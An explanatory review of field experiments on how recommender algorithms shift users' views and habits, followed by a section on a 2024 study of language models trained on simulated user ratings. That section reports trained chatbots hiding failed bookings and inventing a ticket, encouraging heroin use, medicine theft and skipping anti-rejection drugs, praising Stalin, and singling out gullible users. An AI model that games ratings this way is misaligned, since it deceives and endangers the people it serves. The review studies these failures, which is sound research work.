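To find out what the algorithm promoted, the researchers offered participants a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. News organizations' share of posts fell from 26.7% in the chronological feed to 11.3% in the algorithmic feed, while political activists' share rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. The share of conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1%, and that of liberal posts from 32.0% to 33.0%. Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones almost two to one, probably because 46% of the participants were Democrats and 21% were Republicans.

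Gauthier and colleagues attribute the lopsided result to users following accounts that the algorithm showed them. Suppose a user who has always read the chronological feed moves to "For you" and follows a conservative activist she finds there. If she later switches the algorithm off by returning to the chronological feed, she will still see his posts, because that feed shows everyone she follows.

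The researchers checked this on 2,387 participants whose followed accounts they could see. People who had switched the algorithm on were more likely to follow conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts. The share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was also 9.0 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. People who switched the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

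The averages in the table fit this account. If the algorithm changes people soon after they start using it and the change then persists, newcomers should come to resemble established users. After seven weeks, 40.9% of people who had switched the algorithm on lacked a positive view of Zelensky, compared with 41.0% of those who had used it all along. The two groups' policy priorities were also close, at 42.5% and 43.3%.

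But no one in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the persistence is inferred from two different groups of people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more likely to have a degree and more likely to use X for hard news. Reweighting the groups to match on these traits did not remove the pattern, but the researchers accept that unmeasured differences might explain it. For example, people who look for the setting that turns an algorithm off may care more about control and react differently when it comes back.

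It is also uncertain whether following activists changes people's views. Their views might change first and lead them to follow activists. The researchers randomly assigned the feed setting but not the accounts people followed, so they can't tell which came first.

Even if the explanation is right, people's preferences may not have changed lastingly. The user in the example may keep her new opinions only because she keeps reading the activist. If she unfollowed him and her views reverted, the lasting change would have been in her exposure, not her preferences. Researchers could test this by removing these accounts from people's feeds and surveying those people again some weeks later.

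The effects came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed, but the sample was too small to test such differences reliably. Only 85% of participants reported keeping to their assigned feed always or most of the time, so the estimates are probably slightly too low. The experiment took place less than a year after Elon Musk bought the platform, and X has since rewritten its ranking code, so the 2023 figures may not describe the current feed.

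### Rankings designed to reduce hostility

Researchers can also study a platform independently by rearranging its feed inside the user's browser. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) used a browser extension to move posts with hostile or anti-democratic content down people's X feeds for ten days. Affective polarization fell by the equivalent of 2.1 points on a "feeling thermometer", a survey question that asks people how warmly they feel towards each party from 0 to 100. The gap between the two answers measures polarization.

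Stray and colleagues extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 presidential election. They randomly assigned 9,386 desktop users to the platforms' usual rankings or to one of five alternatives, most of them based on language models that classified posts:

- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage.
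- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced them with political posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value.
- *Add News* inserted stories from 95 credible news sources with varied political leanings, matched to the user's interests.

Taken together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations (p < 0.05). The thermometer gap shrank by about 1.5 points, because people felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Stray and colleagues note that the gap has grown by an average of 0.6 points a year in the United States over recent decades, so the effect equals about two and a half years of that trend.

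Only two rankings had significant effects individually. *Add News* reduced the index by 0.044 and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* by 0.042. Trust in others rose by 1.7 points out of 100, but support for partisan violence, empathy across parties, well-being and knowledge of the news did not change. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly under *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*.

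An effect this small could be due to chance, especially because the study had ten main outcomes. The study compared all five rankings with the same control group of 2,729 people, so the fact that all five estimates go in the same direction, which Stray and colleagues point out, is weaker evidence than it seems. If the control group became a little more polarized for other reasons, all five rankings would seem to help. The similar result from Piccardi and colleagues is better support because it comes from different participants.

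Many participants also dropped out. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 met the conditions for analysis, and only 3,739 responded to the final survey. The researchers found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups, which makes bias less likely, but losing so many participants leaves the estimates imprecise.

The true effect of changing the ranking could be larger than the experiment suggests. The extension worked only on desktop browsers, while most people use social media mainly on phones. If a platform changed the ranking for everyone, people who write for attention might also write differently. Stray and colleagues expect that reaching phone users and changing what people write would both increase the effect, but their experiment could not test either.

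These results also qualify the null results from Meta. Nyhan and colleagues had a large enough sample to detect an effect on affective polarization as small as 0.019 standard deviations, so low precision probably does not explain why they found none. The type of change made to the feed may matter more. They demoted posts according to who had shared them, and the share of uncivil content fell only from 3.15% to 2.81%. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts directly, as did one of the two rankings that worked for Stray and colleagues.

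### Influence without evidence of a learned strategy

None of these experiments varied what a platform's ranking system was trained to maximize, so they can't show that any system learned to shift attitudes because doing so raised engagement.

The results on X have at least three possible explanations:

- A ranking system that only predicts immediate reactions could promote activists because their posts get more likes, and readers' views could then change as a side effect.
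- Someone at the company could have favoured certain content deliberately. Gauthier and colleagues say themselves that the effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner.
- The system could have learned that people whose views had shifted came back more often. Only this would be user tampering.

In the experiment, people who switched the algorithm on used X more and became more conservative on some questions. The feed could have caused these two changes separately. Over half of the posts in the algorithmic feed came from entertainment accounts, compared with 42% in the chronological feed, and entertainment can keep people on X without changing their politics.

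The browser experiment gives a rough idea of whether platforms profit from users' hostility. If a platform's ranking had learned to keep people hostile because hostile users spend more time there, a ranking that made them less hostile should reduce that time. The five alternative rankings together reduced active use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but raised it by 0.32 on X. These results are inconclusive because a new ranking also changes how interesting the feed is. People may have left Facebook sooner because the substituted posts bored them.

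A platform could test for tampering directly by randomly assigning users to a myopic or a long-horizon version of the same recommender and surveying their attitudes or tastes before and after. Outsiders could look for a cruder sign in the order of posts, such as the run of right-wing posts that left-wing users received in the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans. The extension on X saved posts only at the beginning and end of the experiment, too rarely to show such a run. Stray and colleagues recorded 196 million items from their participants' feeds over six months, including the feeds of people who kept the usual rankings. An analyst could search these records for runs of unpopular posts followed by a lasting rise in clicks on something else. A ranking system might also produce such runs while exploring what a user likes, so the analyst would need to know how often a myopic system does the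 same.

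## Field experiments on tastes and viewing habits, 2022 to 2026

The simulated recommenders changed what users wanted to click on, a preference more like a taste for thrillers than an opinion of a political party. Three field experiments randomly varied the recommendations real people received and recorded what they then watched or shared. People's behaviour changed in all three, but it is much less clear whether their tastes did.

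### Matched films on MovieLens

MovieLens is a free, noncommercial website that recommends films. It doesn't stream or sell them, so it has no obvious reason to steer people towards one film over another. Users rate films they have seen. The top row of the home page shows eight "top picks" with a predicted rating for each.

Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, ran an experiment there from March to October 2021. For each user, they took the 750 unwatched films with the highest predicted ratings and worked down the list three at a time. Within each set of three, they randomly assigned one film to each of these groups:

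- Control films appeared in neither the top picks nor the researchers' survey.
- Survey-only films could appear in the survey but not in the top picks.
- Recommendable films could appear in both.

When a user returned to the site, the survey showed her the titles and posters of ten films. For each film she hadn't seen, it asked what rating she expected to give it and how certain she was. It left out the site's predicted rating, so she saw the film without being told that MovieLens recommended it. The difference between control and survey-only films therefore measures the effect of exposure, and the difference between survey-only and recommendable films measures the added effect of a recommendation.

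The main analysis covers 1,006 people. The table shows how often they watched films from sets where at least one film had appeared in the survey or the top picks.

| Group of films | Watched, by stricter measure | Watched, judging by ratings alone |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Survey-only | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Recommendable | 3.2% | 3.6% |

Exposure adds 0.2 percentage points on the stricter measure and 1.1 on the measure based on ratings alone. The stricter measure counts a film only if the user had earlier marked it as unwatched or gave a viewing date during the study. Ratings alone probably overstate the effect, because the survey would have reminded people of films they had seen years before and prompted them to rate those films.

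By either measure, recommendation adds more than exposure does. But a top pick appears in the first row of the home page and links to a trailer and a synopsis, while a poster in a survey is easy to forget. Some of the effect that Aridor and colleagues attribute to information may come from this more prominent display.

### Learning about films without changing taste

Suppose months of recommendations gave a user a new taste for thrillers. She would then want to watch thrillers from all three groups, including the control films that the site never recommended. Because the researchers assigned films to the groups at random, each group should contain about the same number of thrillers, so her new taste would largely cancel out of the comparison. Whatever made her more likely to watch the recommended films must have been specific to those films, such as noticing them or expecting to enjoy them.

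Because of this, the experiment is good at isolating beliefs about particular films, but its main comparison could not have detected a change in taste. In the underlying model, each user has a fixed, partly unknown liking for every film and discovers it by watching the film.

The survey answers give some direct evidence that beliefs changed, though only slightly. A recommendation made people more certain about a film and brought their expected rating closer to the site's prediction, but only if they had been unsure about the film. On average, it had neither effect. At the highest level of uncertainty, the published estimates imply that a recommendation moved the expected rating about 0.06 stars closer to the prediction and reduced uncertainty by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

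Those shifts in belief look too small to explain the extra viewing. Elsewhere in the data, one more expected star goes with a rise of about 1.1 percentage points in the chance of watching a film, and moving from complete uncertainty to complete certainty goes with a rise of about 3 points. Even if every expectation moved upwards, these shifts would add only about 0.1 points, whereas recommendation added 1.2 points when the researchers compared only films that had been candidates for both the survey and the top picks.

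The true changes in belief may well have been larger. The researchers could ask about expectations only for films a person had not yet watched, and the people most convinced by a recommendation had often watched the film before the next survey. Recommendations also raised the chance that someone opened a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points, from 1.2%. People who opened a page became more certain, but they chose which pages to open, so something else may have made them more certain.

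*The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), a later version, again finds that information matters more than exposure. It also finds that beliefs drive viewing particularly among less experienced users.

Changed beliefs could still have lasting effects. People in the 2022 study were more certain about films that resembled ones they had already seen. A user who watches one Korean thriller because the site recommended it may therefore feel more certain about the next, and a year later she may have watched many. Her viewing record would look as if the site had given her a new taste, though she may only have discovered something she would always have liked.

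### A near-random feed in India

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment in which a platform largely stopped personalizing some users' feeds, whereas everyone on MovieLens kept a personalized home page. The platform, which Kalra calls TipTop to keep it anonymous, resembles TikTok and has about 200 million users in India. From February 2023, it gave about 2 million randomly chosen users a feed that ignored their past behaviour, while about 6 million others kept the usual one. Users had agreed to such tests in the terms of service but did not know they were in one.

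TipTop represents each user's interests as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and ranks posts by how well they match it. Kalra's experiment replaced the treated users' embeddings with random ones drawn from around the average user's, so these users' feeds were closer to the average user's than to an even sample of everything on the platform.

Kalra analysed the first month of data from 231,814 active users who had chosen Hindi. He counted a post as toxic if Perspective, software developed at Google, scored its text above 0.2 out of 1. Most of the toxic political posts attacked India's Muslim minority. The table compares all users with the fifths of users who had seen the smallest and largest proportions of toxic posts before the experiment.

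| First month of the experiment | All users | Lowest fifth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts seen with the usual feed | 19 | 10 | 38 |
| Change in toxic posts seen | −27% | about 3 more posts | −49% |
| Change in toxic posts shared | −20% | no increase | −34% |
| Change in all posts seen | −14% | no decrease | −23% |

The average treated user also spent 35% less time on TipTop, a drop of about two and a half hours a month. Personalization therefore greatly increased the time people spent on the platform, but it could have done so just by finding posts that suited their existing tastes.

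### How stable the demand for toxic posts was

Treated users shared fewer toxic posts but a larger fraction of those they saw, an increase Kalra puts at 18%. The totals in the table imply only about 10%, probably because the 18% figure averages the change across users. Kalra concludes that people's behaviour is hard to change and that they seek out content they like when the feed stops supplying it.

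Some of the evidence supports this. In a later survey, the treated users who had seen the most toxic content reported spending more time on other platforms, which suggests that they still wanted such content after TipTop showed them less of it. Treated users also searched TipTop more often, but posts found by searching made up only 0.004% of all shared posts, far too few to explain the higher sharing rate.

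That rate could have risen without anyone looking harder for toxic posts. For example, a user might forward one toxic post to a WhatsApp group every day. If she sees four a day with the usual feed and two with the random feed, her rate rises from a quarter to a half only because she sees fewer of them.

Kalra also fits a model in which reducing a user's exposure to toxic content by 1% reduces toxic sharing by only 0.16%. The table suggests a stronger response, since toxic sharing among the most exposed users fell by about 0.7% for every 1% fall in toxic posts seen. The estimates differ largely because many of those users shared less of everything, and the model separates that decline from changes in what they choose to share.

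More importantly for the question of taste, the model assumes that each user's preferences are fixed and that the feed already matched them before the experiment. If TipTop's algorithm had given someone a taste for hateful posts over the previous year, that taste would still count in the model as the user's own. Removing personalization from established users, like switching off X's algorithm, provides little evidence about how personalization affected them when they joined.

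Users in the lowest fifth provide a test in the other direction, because the random feed showed them more toxic content than before. They did not share more of it, but they saw only about three extra toxic posts in a month. That could easily be too few to affect what they shared, even if much heavier exposure would affect it.

After the random feed ended, Kalra surveyed more than 8,000 people and found no difference in political attitudes between the groups. The survey was precise enough to rule out differences of 5 percentage points. But if the people who viewed the most toxic posts found them on other apps, their total exposure may not have fallen much.

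### Sleep reminders and late-night viewing

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines what people do when a working recommendation algorithm learns something new about them. The study took place on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. For a campaign from 29 April to 6 May 2022, 28 celebrities recorded clips of under 30 seconds telling viewers it was late and they should go to bed.

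The platform randomly assigned 10% of users to receive the campaign. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it raised the reminders' ranking scores for each of these users until one appeared in that user's feed. A typical user's feed contains about 400 videos a day, so the campaign directly replaced at most one of them.

Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from each group. In the treatment group, 18.5% received a reminder clip, compared with 2.3% in the control group, where the ordinary ranking could still show the clips. Over the campaign week, people assigned to the treatment group used the app 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more overall. The 14.75% figure includes everyone assigned to the treatment group, most of whom never saw a reminder.

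The estimated rise in late-night use is 93% for people who saw a reminder only because of the campaign. That percentage is probably too high, because it compares their extra viewing with an average that includes people who were asleep. Anyone who received a boosted reminder was already on the app after 1 a.m. and presumably used it more at night than average.

The effect outlasted the campaign. In weekly data, late-night use was 13.8% higher in the campaign week, 6.9% higher one week later and 3.6% higher eight weeks later. The increase in total use was smaller and no longer detectable by the seventh week.

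Among people who hadn't used the app late at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use fell slightly, though the result was only borderline significant. The reminder may have worked as intended on a few of them.

### A changed user or a changed algorithm

Luo and colleagues think the reminders changed the algorithm by revealing an interest in celebrity videos that it had underestimated. A recommender that seldom shows someone a category gets little evidence about whether she likes it, and may keep showing it rarely. They also assume in their model that the platform updates its recommendations only when its estimate of a user's taste has changed enough to justify an update.

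Suppose a user's interest in celebrity content is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, the platform estimates it at 0.5, and the platform changes her feed only when its estimate moves by more than 0.1. Ordinary viewing provides little evidence, so the estimate moves only a tenth of the way towards her true interest, to 0.54, and the feed stays the same. The campaign produces more informative reactions, which move the estimate halfway, to 0.70, and the feed changes to match. In the model, the quality of the match is one minus the squared gap between taste and feed, so the quality rises from 0.84 to 0.96. The user watches more even though her taste stays at 0.9.

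To distinguish this from a change in the user, the researchers split viewing into two parts:

videos played = videos recommended × fraction of recommended videos played

The platform determines what appears in the feed, and the user determines whether to play it. If the reminders had worked as advertisements for celebrities, people should have become especially likely to play celebrity videos and related content when these appeared. If the algorithm had changed its estimate, the feed should have contained more of that content.

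The researchers scored 38 categories by how often they appeared alongside celebrity entertainment in the feeds of its keenest viewers before the campaign. Categories with higher scores gained a larger share of the feed (p < 0.001). People also became more likely to play what the platform recommended in nearly every category, but this increase had no clear relationship with the score (p = 0.23). Based on the published estimates and p-values, the two slopes differ by roughly 2.7 standard errors if their errors are independent. Time spent on live streams, which the short-video ranking does not control, did not change, so the results probably don't just reflect people liking the app more.

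This is good evidence that the feed changed, but the researchers infer the algorithm's update from its recommendations, and a change in the user could have caused that update. Suppose the campaign gave someone a taste for celebrity gossip. She would watch more of it, and a responsive recommender would soon show her more. She might then play the same fraction of the gossip in her feed as before. Splitting the increase in her viewing into supply and response would then make the algorithm look responsible, even though her taste had changed first.

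The mix of categories also doesn't fully fit the explanation. During the campaign week, the share of celebrity entertainment in the feed rose by 1.5% and that of games by 3.9%. In the following eight weeks, the increase for celebrity entertainment fell to 0.6%, while the increase for games stayed at 3.9%. People who are awake at 2 a.m. may watch more gaming videos, in which case staying up late would have caused some of the change in the feed, rather than the other way around.

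Luo and colleagues also report that the celebrity share of the feed rose most among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, as their model predicts. The differences between these users and the rest were not statistically significant, so they provide little further evidence for the model.

A platform could distinguish between the two explanations by restoring some treated users' profiles to their state before the campaign and leaving the others unchanged. If late-night viewing dropped only in the restored group, that would mean the algorithm's new estimate had kept it high. If it stayed high in both groups, the users themselves had probably changed.

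Even if the researchers are right, the result isn't evidence of user tampering, because a system could keep people up later just by matching their tastes better.

### Months of viewing without a fixed menu

The sleep study tracked viewing for eight weeks after its intervention ended. The MovieLens study lasted about six months, but its experimental recommendations continued throughout, so it doesn't show which effects would have persisted without them. Kalra's random feed ran until the end of 2023, but the 2025 paper analyses only viewing and sharing in the first month and leaves the later months to future work. Aridor and colleagues cite earlier studies on YouTube, Spotify and other platforms as evidence that recommendations affect consumption. These three experiments also mainly measured consumption.

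None of the three experiments gave people the same set of options before and after their recommendations changed. MovieLens could do this fairly cheaply. It could recommend mostly documentaries to a random half of its users for six months, then ask everyone to choose from the same unranked list of unfamiliar films. To separate taste from belief, it could show everyone trailers and reviews for every film, so that both halves knew roughly the same amount about their options. It could then repeat the test some months after restoring the usual recommendations.

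TipTop may already have much of the data for a related test. The treated users in Kalra's experiment spent almost eleven months with something close to the random recommender that Carroll and colleagues used as a baseline. If TipTop later gave them and the control group identical feeds for a few days, any difference in what the two groups chose to watch would be better evidence about their tastes than the number of posts they shared while their feeds differed.

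## Language models trained on simulated user ratings, 2024

In *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training teaches chatbots to influence their users when they gain by doing so. They trained language models to earn good ratings from simulated users, and the models learned to lie about failed bookings and to encourage users to act on dangerous urges. Two members of the team, Carroll and Dragan, had also worked on the 2022 method for estimating preference shifts, which likewise used no training data from real users.

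Companies have good reasons to train on users' ratings. Thumbs-up clicks cost nothing to collect, while paid raters are expensive, and users who like a chatbot's replies will probably use it more.

### The training loop

The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already gone through safety training. The researchers then repeated a cycle:

1. The chatbot talks to a batch of simulated users.
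2. A second language model takes the user's point of view and rates each of the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.
3. A program ranks the conversations by rating. It keeps the top sixteenth as positive examples and the bottom sixteenth as negative ones.
4. Training makes the replies in the positive examples more likely and those in the negative examples less likely.
5. The updated chatbot starts a new batch of conversations.

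They continued until the ratings stopped rising, then evaluated the version with the highest ratings, because a company would presumably choose that one.

In three of the four settings, the rater was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the fourth, the team used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini because Llama's ratings were not realistic enough. The rater's score is an average over all ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability it gives each one. If the rater gives a 30% probability to a 7, 60% to an 8 and 10% to a 9, the score is 7.8. This lets the program rank two replies that would both have received an 8.

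The top and bottom groups represent thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The researchers had tried asking language models directly to give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down occasionally, but the models were very bad at following that instruction.

For most runs, each cycle used 160 starting prompts per environment and one conversation per prompt, which gave ten positive and ten negative conversations. With only one conversation per prompt, the program compares replies to different users, so a mediocre reply to an easily pleased user can rank above a good reply to a harsh one. This adds noise, but replies that please users should still be more common among the top-ranked replies.

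The chatbot gets no instruction to deceive anyone. Its replies vary at random, and training reinforces whichever variations earn the best ratings. A safety-trained model rarely produces the harmful replies that would score highest, so training was not certain to reinforce them. Williams and colleagues were surprised that harmful behaviour appeared within a few training cycles and then became more extreme.

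### Learning from single ratings

Standard training from human feedback needs comparisons between two replies to the same prompt. A thumbs-up applies to only one reply, so the team used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each reply. Ethayarajh and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *KTO*, and in their experiments it matched or outperformed methods that use comparisons.

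KTO measures how much more likely a reply has become since training began. It compares the current model with a fixed reference copy:

r = log (probability of the reply now ÷ probability under the reference copy)

*MR-Align* (2025), which uses KTO to make models more factual, calls r the "implicit reward". Training then tries to reduce a loss for each example. In the form given by *SLIME* (2026), a paper on a related method, the losses are:

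- desirable reply: λ_D × (1 − σ(β(r − z₀)))
- undesirable reply: λ_U × σ(β(r − z₀))

Here σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The two λs set how much each kind of example counts, β sets how quickly the curve rises, and z₀ is a reference point based on how far the model has moved, on average, from the reference copy.

Suppose a well-rated reply is 100 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and training makes each token 10.5% more likely. Then r is about 10. With λ_D = 1, z₀ = 0 and the team's setting of β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.50 to 0.27. Raising r by another 10 lowers the loss to 0.12, and a further 10 lowers it to 0.05. The reductions shrink at each step, so once a reply is much more likely than before training, further increases in its probability reduce the loss very little.

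The loss also depends on the reference point. If the model has drifted by 5 on average, the reply with r = 10 is only 5 above the reference point, and its loss is 0.38 instead of 0.27. The reference point comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of decision-making. According to *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), which applies KTO to image generators, the theory holds that people value an outcome relative to a reference point, such as their current wealth, and not only in absolute terms.

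Neither formula takes account of whether a reply is true or good for the user.

### Four kinds of conversation

The team built four settings in which they expected ratings to reward bad behaviour. Each has several sub-environments, such as gambling or hotel reservations.

| Setting | Sub-environments | Starting prompts | Chatbot replies per conversation | What the simulated user rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
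| Therapy talk | 12 | 76,800 | 1 | Support for a harmful urge |
| Booking assistance | 4 | 12,800 | 2 | A conversation without errors |
| Action advice | 8 | 25,600 | 2 | Replies that fit the user's mood |
| Political questions | 4 | 12,800 | 1 | Agreement with the user's ideology |

The study used 28 sub-environments and 128,000 starting prompts. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 3,200 prompts for each sub-environment, and therapy talk has two sets because the team also created users who reward sound advice. The main results come from runs in which every user was gameable, meaning harmful replies could lead the user to give positive feedback.

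The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to score conversations for harm, deception and similar qualities, then calculated the share that scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For action advice, they instead used the simulation's own record of how often the user takes the harmful action.

The Llama model was almost entirely harmless before training, apart from some bad advice in the action-advice setting. The share of harmful responses rose "dramatically" after training, according to the team's LessWrong summary, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*.

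### A failed booking

In booking assistance, a user asks the chatbot to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event. The chatbot can call a booking tool, but the simulated tool always returns an error. The user can't see the error, so the chatbot can admit the failure or hide it.

The rater's instructions say that the user "doesn't like errors" and don't mention honesty. A chatbot that admits the failure therefore tends to get a low rating, even though it didn't cause the failure.

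The 2025 conference version of *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues) gives an example of a model's responses before and after training. A user wants a weekend pass to a film festival that runs from 20 to 25 June, but the ticket search fails. The original model mentions a slight technical issue and offers to try again. The trained model claims to have found the information, invents a pass for 23 to 25 June at $50, and offers to book it.

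The ranking step can make a rare reply become common. Suppose that, of 160 chatbot replies, 150 admit the error and score around 4, while ten don't mention it and score around 6. Those ten are only 6% of the batch, but they make up all of the positive examples. After the update, more replies leave out the error. Some also imply that the booking worked, and if those score 8, they become the next set of positive examples.

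The chatbot's instructions forbid it to give ticket details that did not come from a successful tool call, so the invented festival pass breaks an explicit rule. But they also state that users can't see error messages and won't know about an error unless the chatbot mentions it. This may have made it easier for the model to learn to hide errors, although the original model had the same instructions and usually admitted the error.

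Training also produced tactics other than lying. Sometimes the chatbot acted as if the tool had not failed and asked for more details. At other times it cast doubt on the plan, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather, and a user who then gave up on the trip would never find out that the booking had failed.

The lie works only because the user gives the rating immediately. A couple who arrive at a restaurant and find they have no table would presumably rate the chatbot very badly, but by then training has already used their first rating. A longer horizon created the incentive to influence people in the simulated recommenders, whereas here a horizon long enough to include the evening at the restaurant would probably remove the incentive to lie.

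### Users who want approval

In therapy talk, the chatbot receives a user profile with details such as age, job, history and character traits, followed by a message about a problem. The problems range from overspending and social isolation to theft and violence. Gameable users already want to do something harmful, and the rater's instructions state this. In the overspending sub-environment, for example, the instructions say that the user would like the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend.

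During training, the chatbot began to encourage harmful behaviour instead of discussing its consequences. One simulated user was a chef who had promised his wife he would stay off heroin after an overdose but was nervous about a visit from a food critic. The trained model told him that a small hit was a great idea. It also encouraged a pharmacist with a gambling problem to take medicine from work and sell it, and advised her on how to avoid notice.

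Encouragement predictably scored well, given the rater's instructions. The result is informative because safety training had taught the chatbot to discourage such behaviour, and a few rounds of ratings were enough to reverse this.

The chatbot's behaviour also depended on which users rewarded it. When the team mixed gameable users with users who gave low ratings for encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage mainly the gameable ones, even when they made up only 2% of users. This is close to a test of whether the chatbot pursues reward.

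The harm scores for therapy talk depend partly on the information given to the judge, GPT-4o-mini. In follow-up runs, the researchers removed the profile that marked a user as gullible, and the judge no longer counted encouragement as harmful on milder topics such as overeating. The researchers estimate that this limited the measured share of harmful responses to about 85%, while on the most dangerous topics it still reached 100%.

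The political questions are a simpler case, in which the chatbot is rewarded for agreeing with the user. The simulated users are liberal, conservative, socialist or alt-right. Claude wrote their messages and was told to ask questions that look neutral but reveal the user's position on reflection, so the chatbot has to infer what the user thinks. The rater knows the user's ideology and favours replies that match it.

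The original model already tended to agree with users, and training strengthened this tendency. When one user suggested that effective leaders had needed force, the trained model praised Stalin and called violence absolutely necessary in politics. Williams and colleagues note that only one of the four political sub-environments produced particularly problematic replies.

### Persuading someone who is undecided

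Users in action advice are undecided about doing something risky, such as gambling or skipping medication, and ask the chatbot whether to do it. Claude's instructions specified users who were very unsure and had some reason to hold back.

After the chatbot's first reply, GPT-4o-mini estimates on a scale from 1 to 5 how likely the user is to go ahead. A program converts this estimate into a probability and uses it to draw the outcome at random. (The paper describes the conversion as a sigmoid of the average score, but a sigmoid of scores from 1 to 5 is never below 73%, so the code presumably rescales the score first.) The user then reports what happened, the chatbot replies again, and the rater scores that reply too.

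In this simulation, users who go ahead always have a good experience. The instructions to the rater describe the user as emotional and likely to rate replies according to how they feel. The first reply can therefore affect the second rating through what the user does:

advice → user's action → user's mood → later rating

Suppose the user rates the first reply 6 regardless of its content, and the second 8 if they went ahead or 5 if they held back. If a clear warning leaves a 20% chance that the user goes ahead, the expected second rating is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.6, and the average for the conversation is 5.8. If encouragement raises the chance to 80%, the expected second rating is 7.4 and the average is 6.7. Encouragement would still produce the higher average if it lowered the first rating by less than 1.8 points.

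The trained chatbot left out the drawbacks of the harmful action and greatly increased how often users took it. In one conversation, an organ transplant patient asked whether it was safe to skip a dose of their anti-rejection drug. The chatbot replied that missing one dose surely wouldn't make a huge difference. The user skipped it and reported feeling free, and the chatbot celebrated with them. The conversation ended there, so any damage to the organ could not affect the rating.

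It is unclear how much of this behaviour came from its effect on the later rating. An emotional user may also rate a reassuring first reply higher than a warning, which would reward encouragement immediately. The researchers could separate the two effects by running the same setting with a user whose mood didn't depend on the chatbot's action. If the chatbot still learned to encourage people, the immediate rating would be enough to explain the behaviour.

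### Gaming a rating or changing a preference

Williams and colleagues call all of these behaviours feedback gaming. They considered "feedback tampering", a term from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, but thought it fitted deeper, more lasting changes in people, such as to their preferences or values. The distinction depends on whether a system exploits a flaw in how people give ratings or changes the people so that they rate differently. They concede that their results could be described mathematically either way.

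Changing a preference is only one way to earn a better rating, and in these settings the chatbot mostly didn't need it.

In the therapy-talk simulation, the chef wants heroin before the chatbot says anything. The chatbot raises its rating by approving of that wish, much as a myopic recommender shows people what they already like. The conversation ends after one reply, so the simulation includes no later point at which the chef's wishes could have changed. The same is true of the political-questions simulation, where the user arrives with an opinion and the chatbot endorses it.

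In booking assistance, the chatbot makes the user falsely believe that a table is reserved, but it doesn't change what dinner the user wants.

Action advice comes closest to user tampering, because the chatbot earns a better rating later by changing what the user does now. However, it changes a decision, which need not involve a change in preferences. The transplant patient wanted both to stay healthy and to avoid side effects, and the chatbot may have swayed the decision by playing down the risk. The program does not represent a lasting preference for skipping medication, whereas the 2022 simulation of recommenders gave each user a preference vector that the researchers could track.

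These experiments are therefore evidence of learned manipulation but not of preference shifts. A study of preference shifts would need simulated users whose wishes carry over from one conversation to the next. Researchers could then check whether weeks of approval from the chatbot strengthened a user's harmful urges, and whether the chatbot received higher ratings as a result.

### Other models and another method

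The team repeated the training with three models from Google's Gemma-2 family, which have 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with the Llama model's 8 billion. The 2025 paper concludes that a variety of safety-trained models learned to use harmful strategies to get positive feedback. The results are therefore unlikely to depend on a quirk of Llama. But all four models are probably much smaller than the leading commercial chatbots of the time, so the experiments don't establish what happens with larger models.

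Williams and colleagues also found similar results without KTO. Their earliest experiments used a version of Expert Iteration, which trains the model to imitate its best-rated conversations and ignores the worst, although training was slower and less reliable than with KTO. They argue that the training method should matter little because the underlying problem is the feedback. Their evidence for this is limited, since both methods start by selecting the model's own top-rated conversations.

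The learned behaviour also carried over to sub-environments that the researchers had held out of training, and sometimes to other settings. For instance, a model trained only on action advice consistently lied about bookings when tested in booking assistance. This suggests that training sometimes taught models a broader tendency to please users than any one setting required.

The team did not repeat the experiments with real users because collecting ratings over many rounds would have been very costly and possibly unethical. They instead cited a study by Wen and colleagues that found similar effects with human raters in less dangerous settings.

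### Conversations of up to ten turns

In theory, longer conversations should give a chatbot more chances to influence people, as longer horizons did for simulated recommenders. In exploratory runs with horizons of up to ten steps, Williams and colleagues found that training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They conclude that their method was not good enough at learning over many steps.

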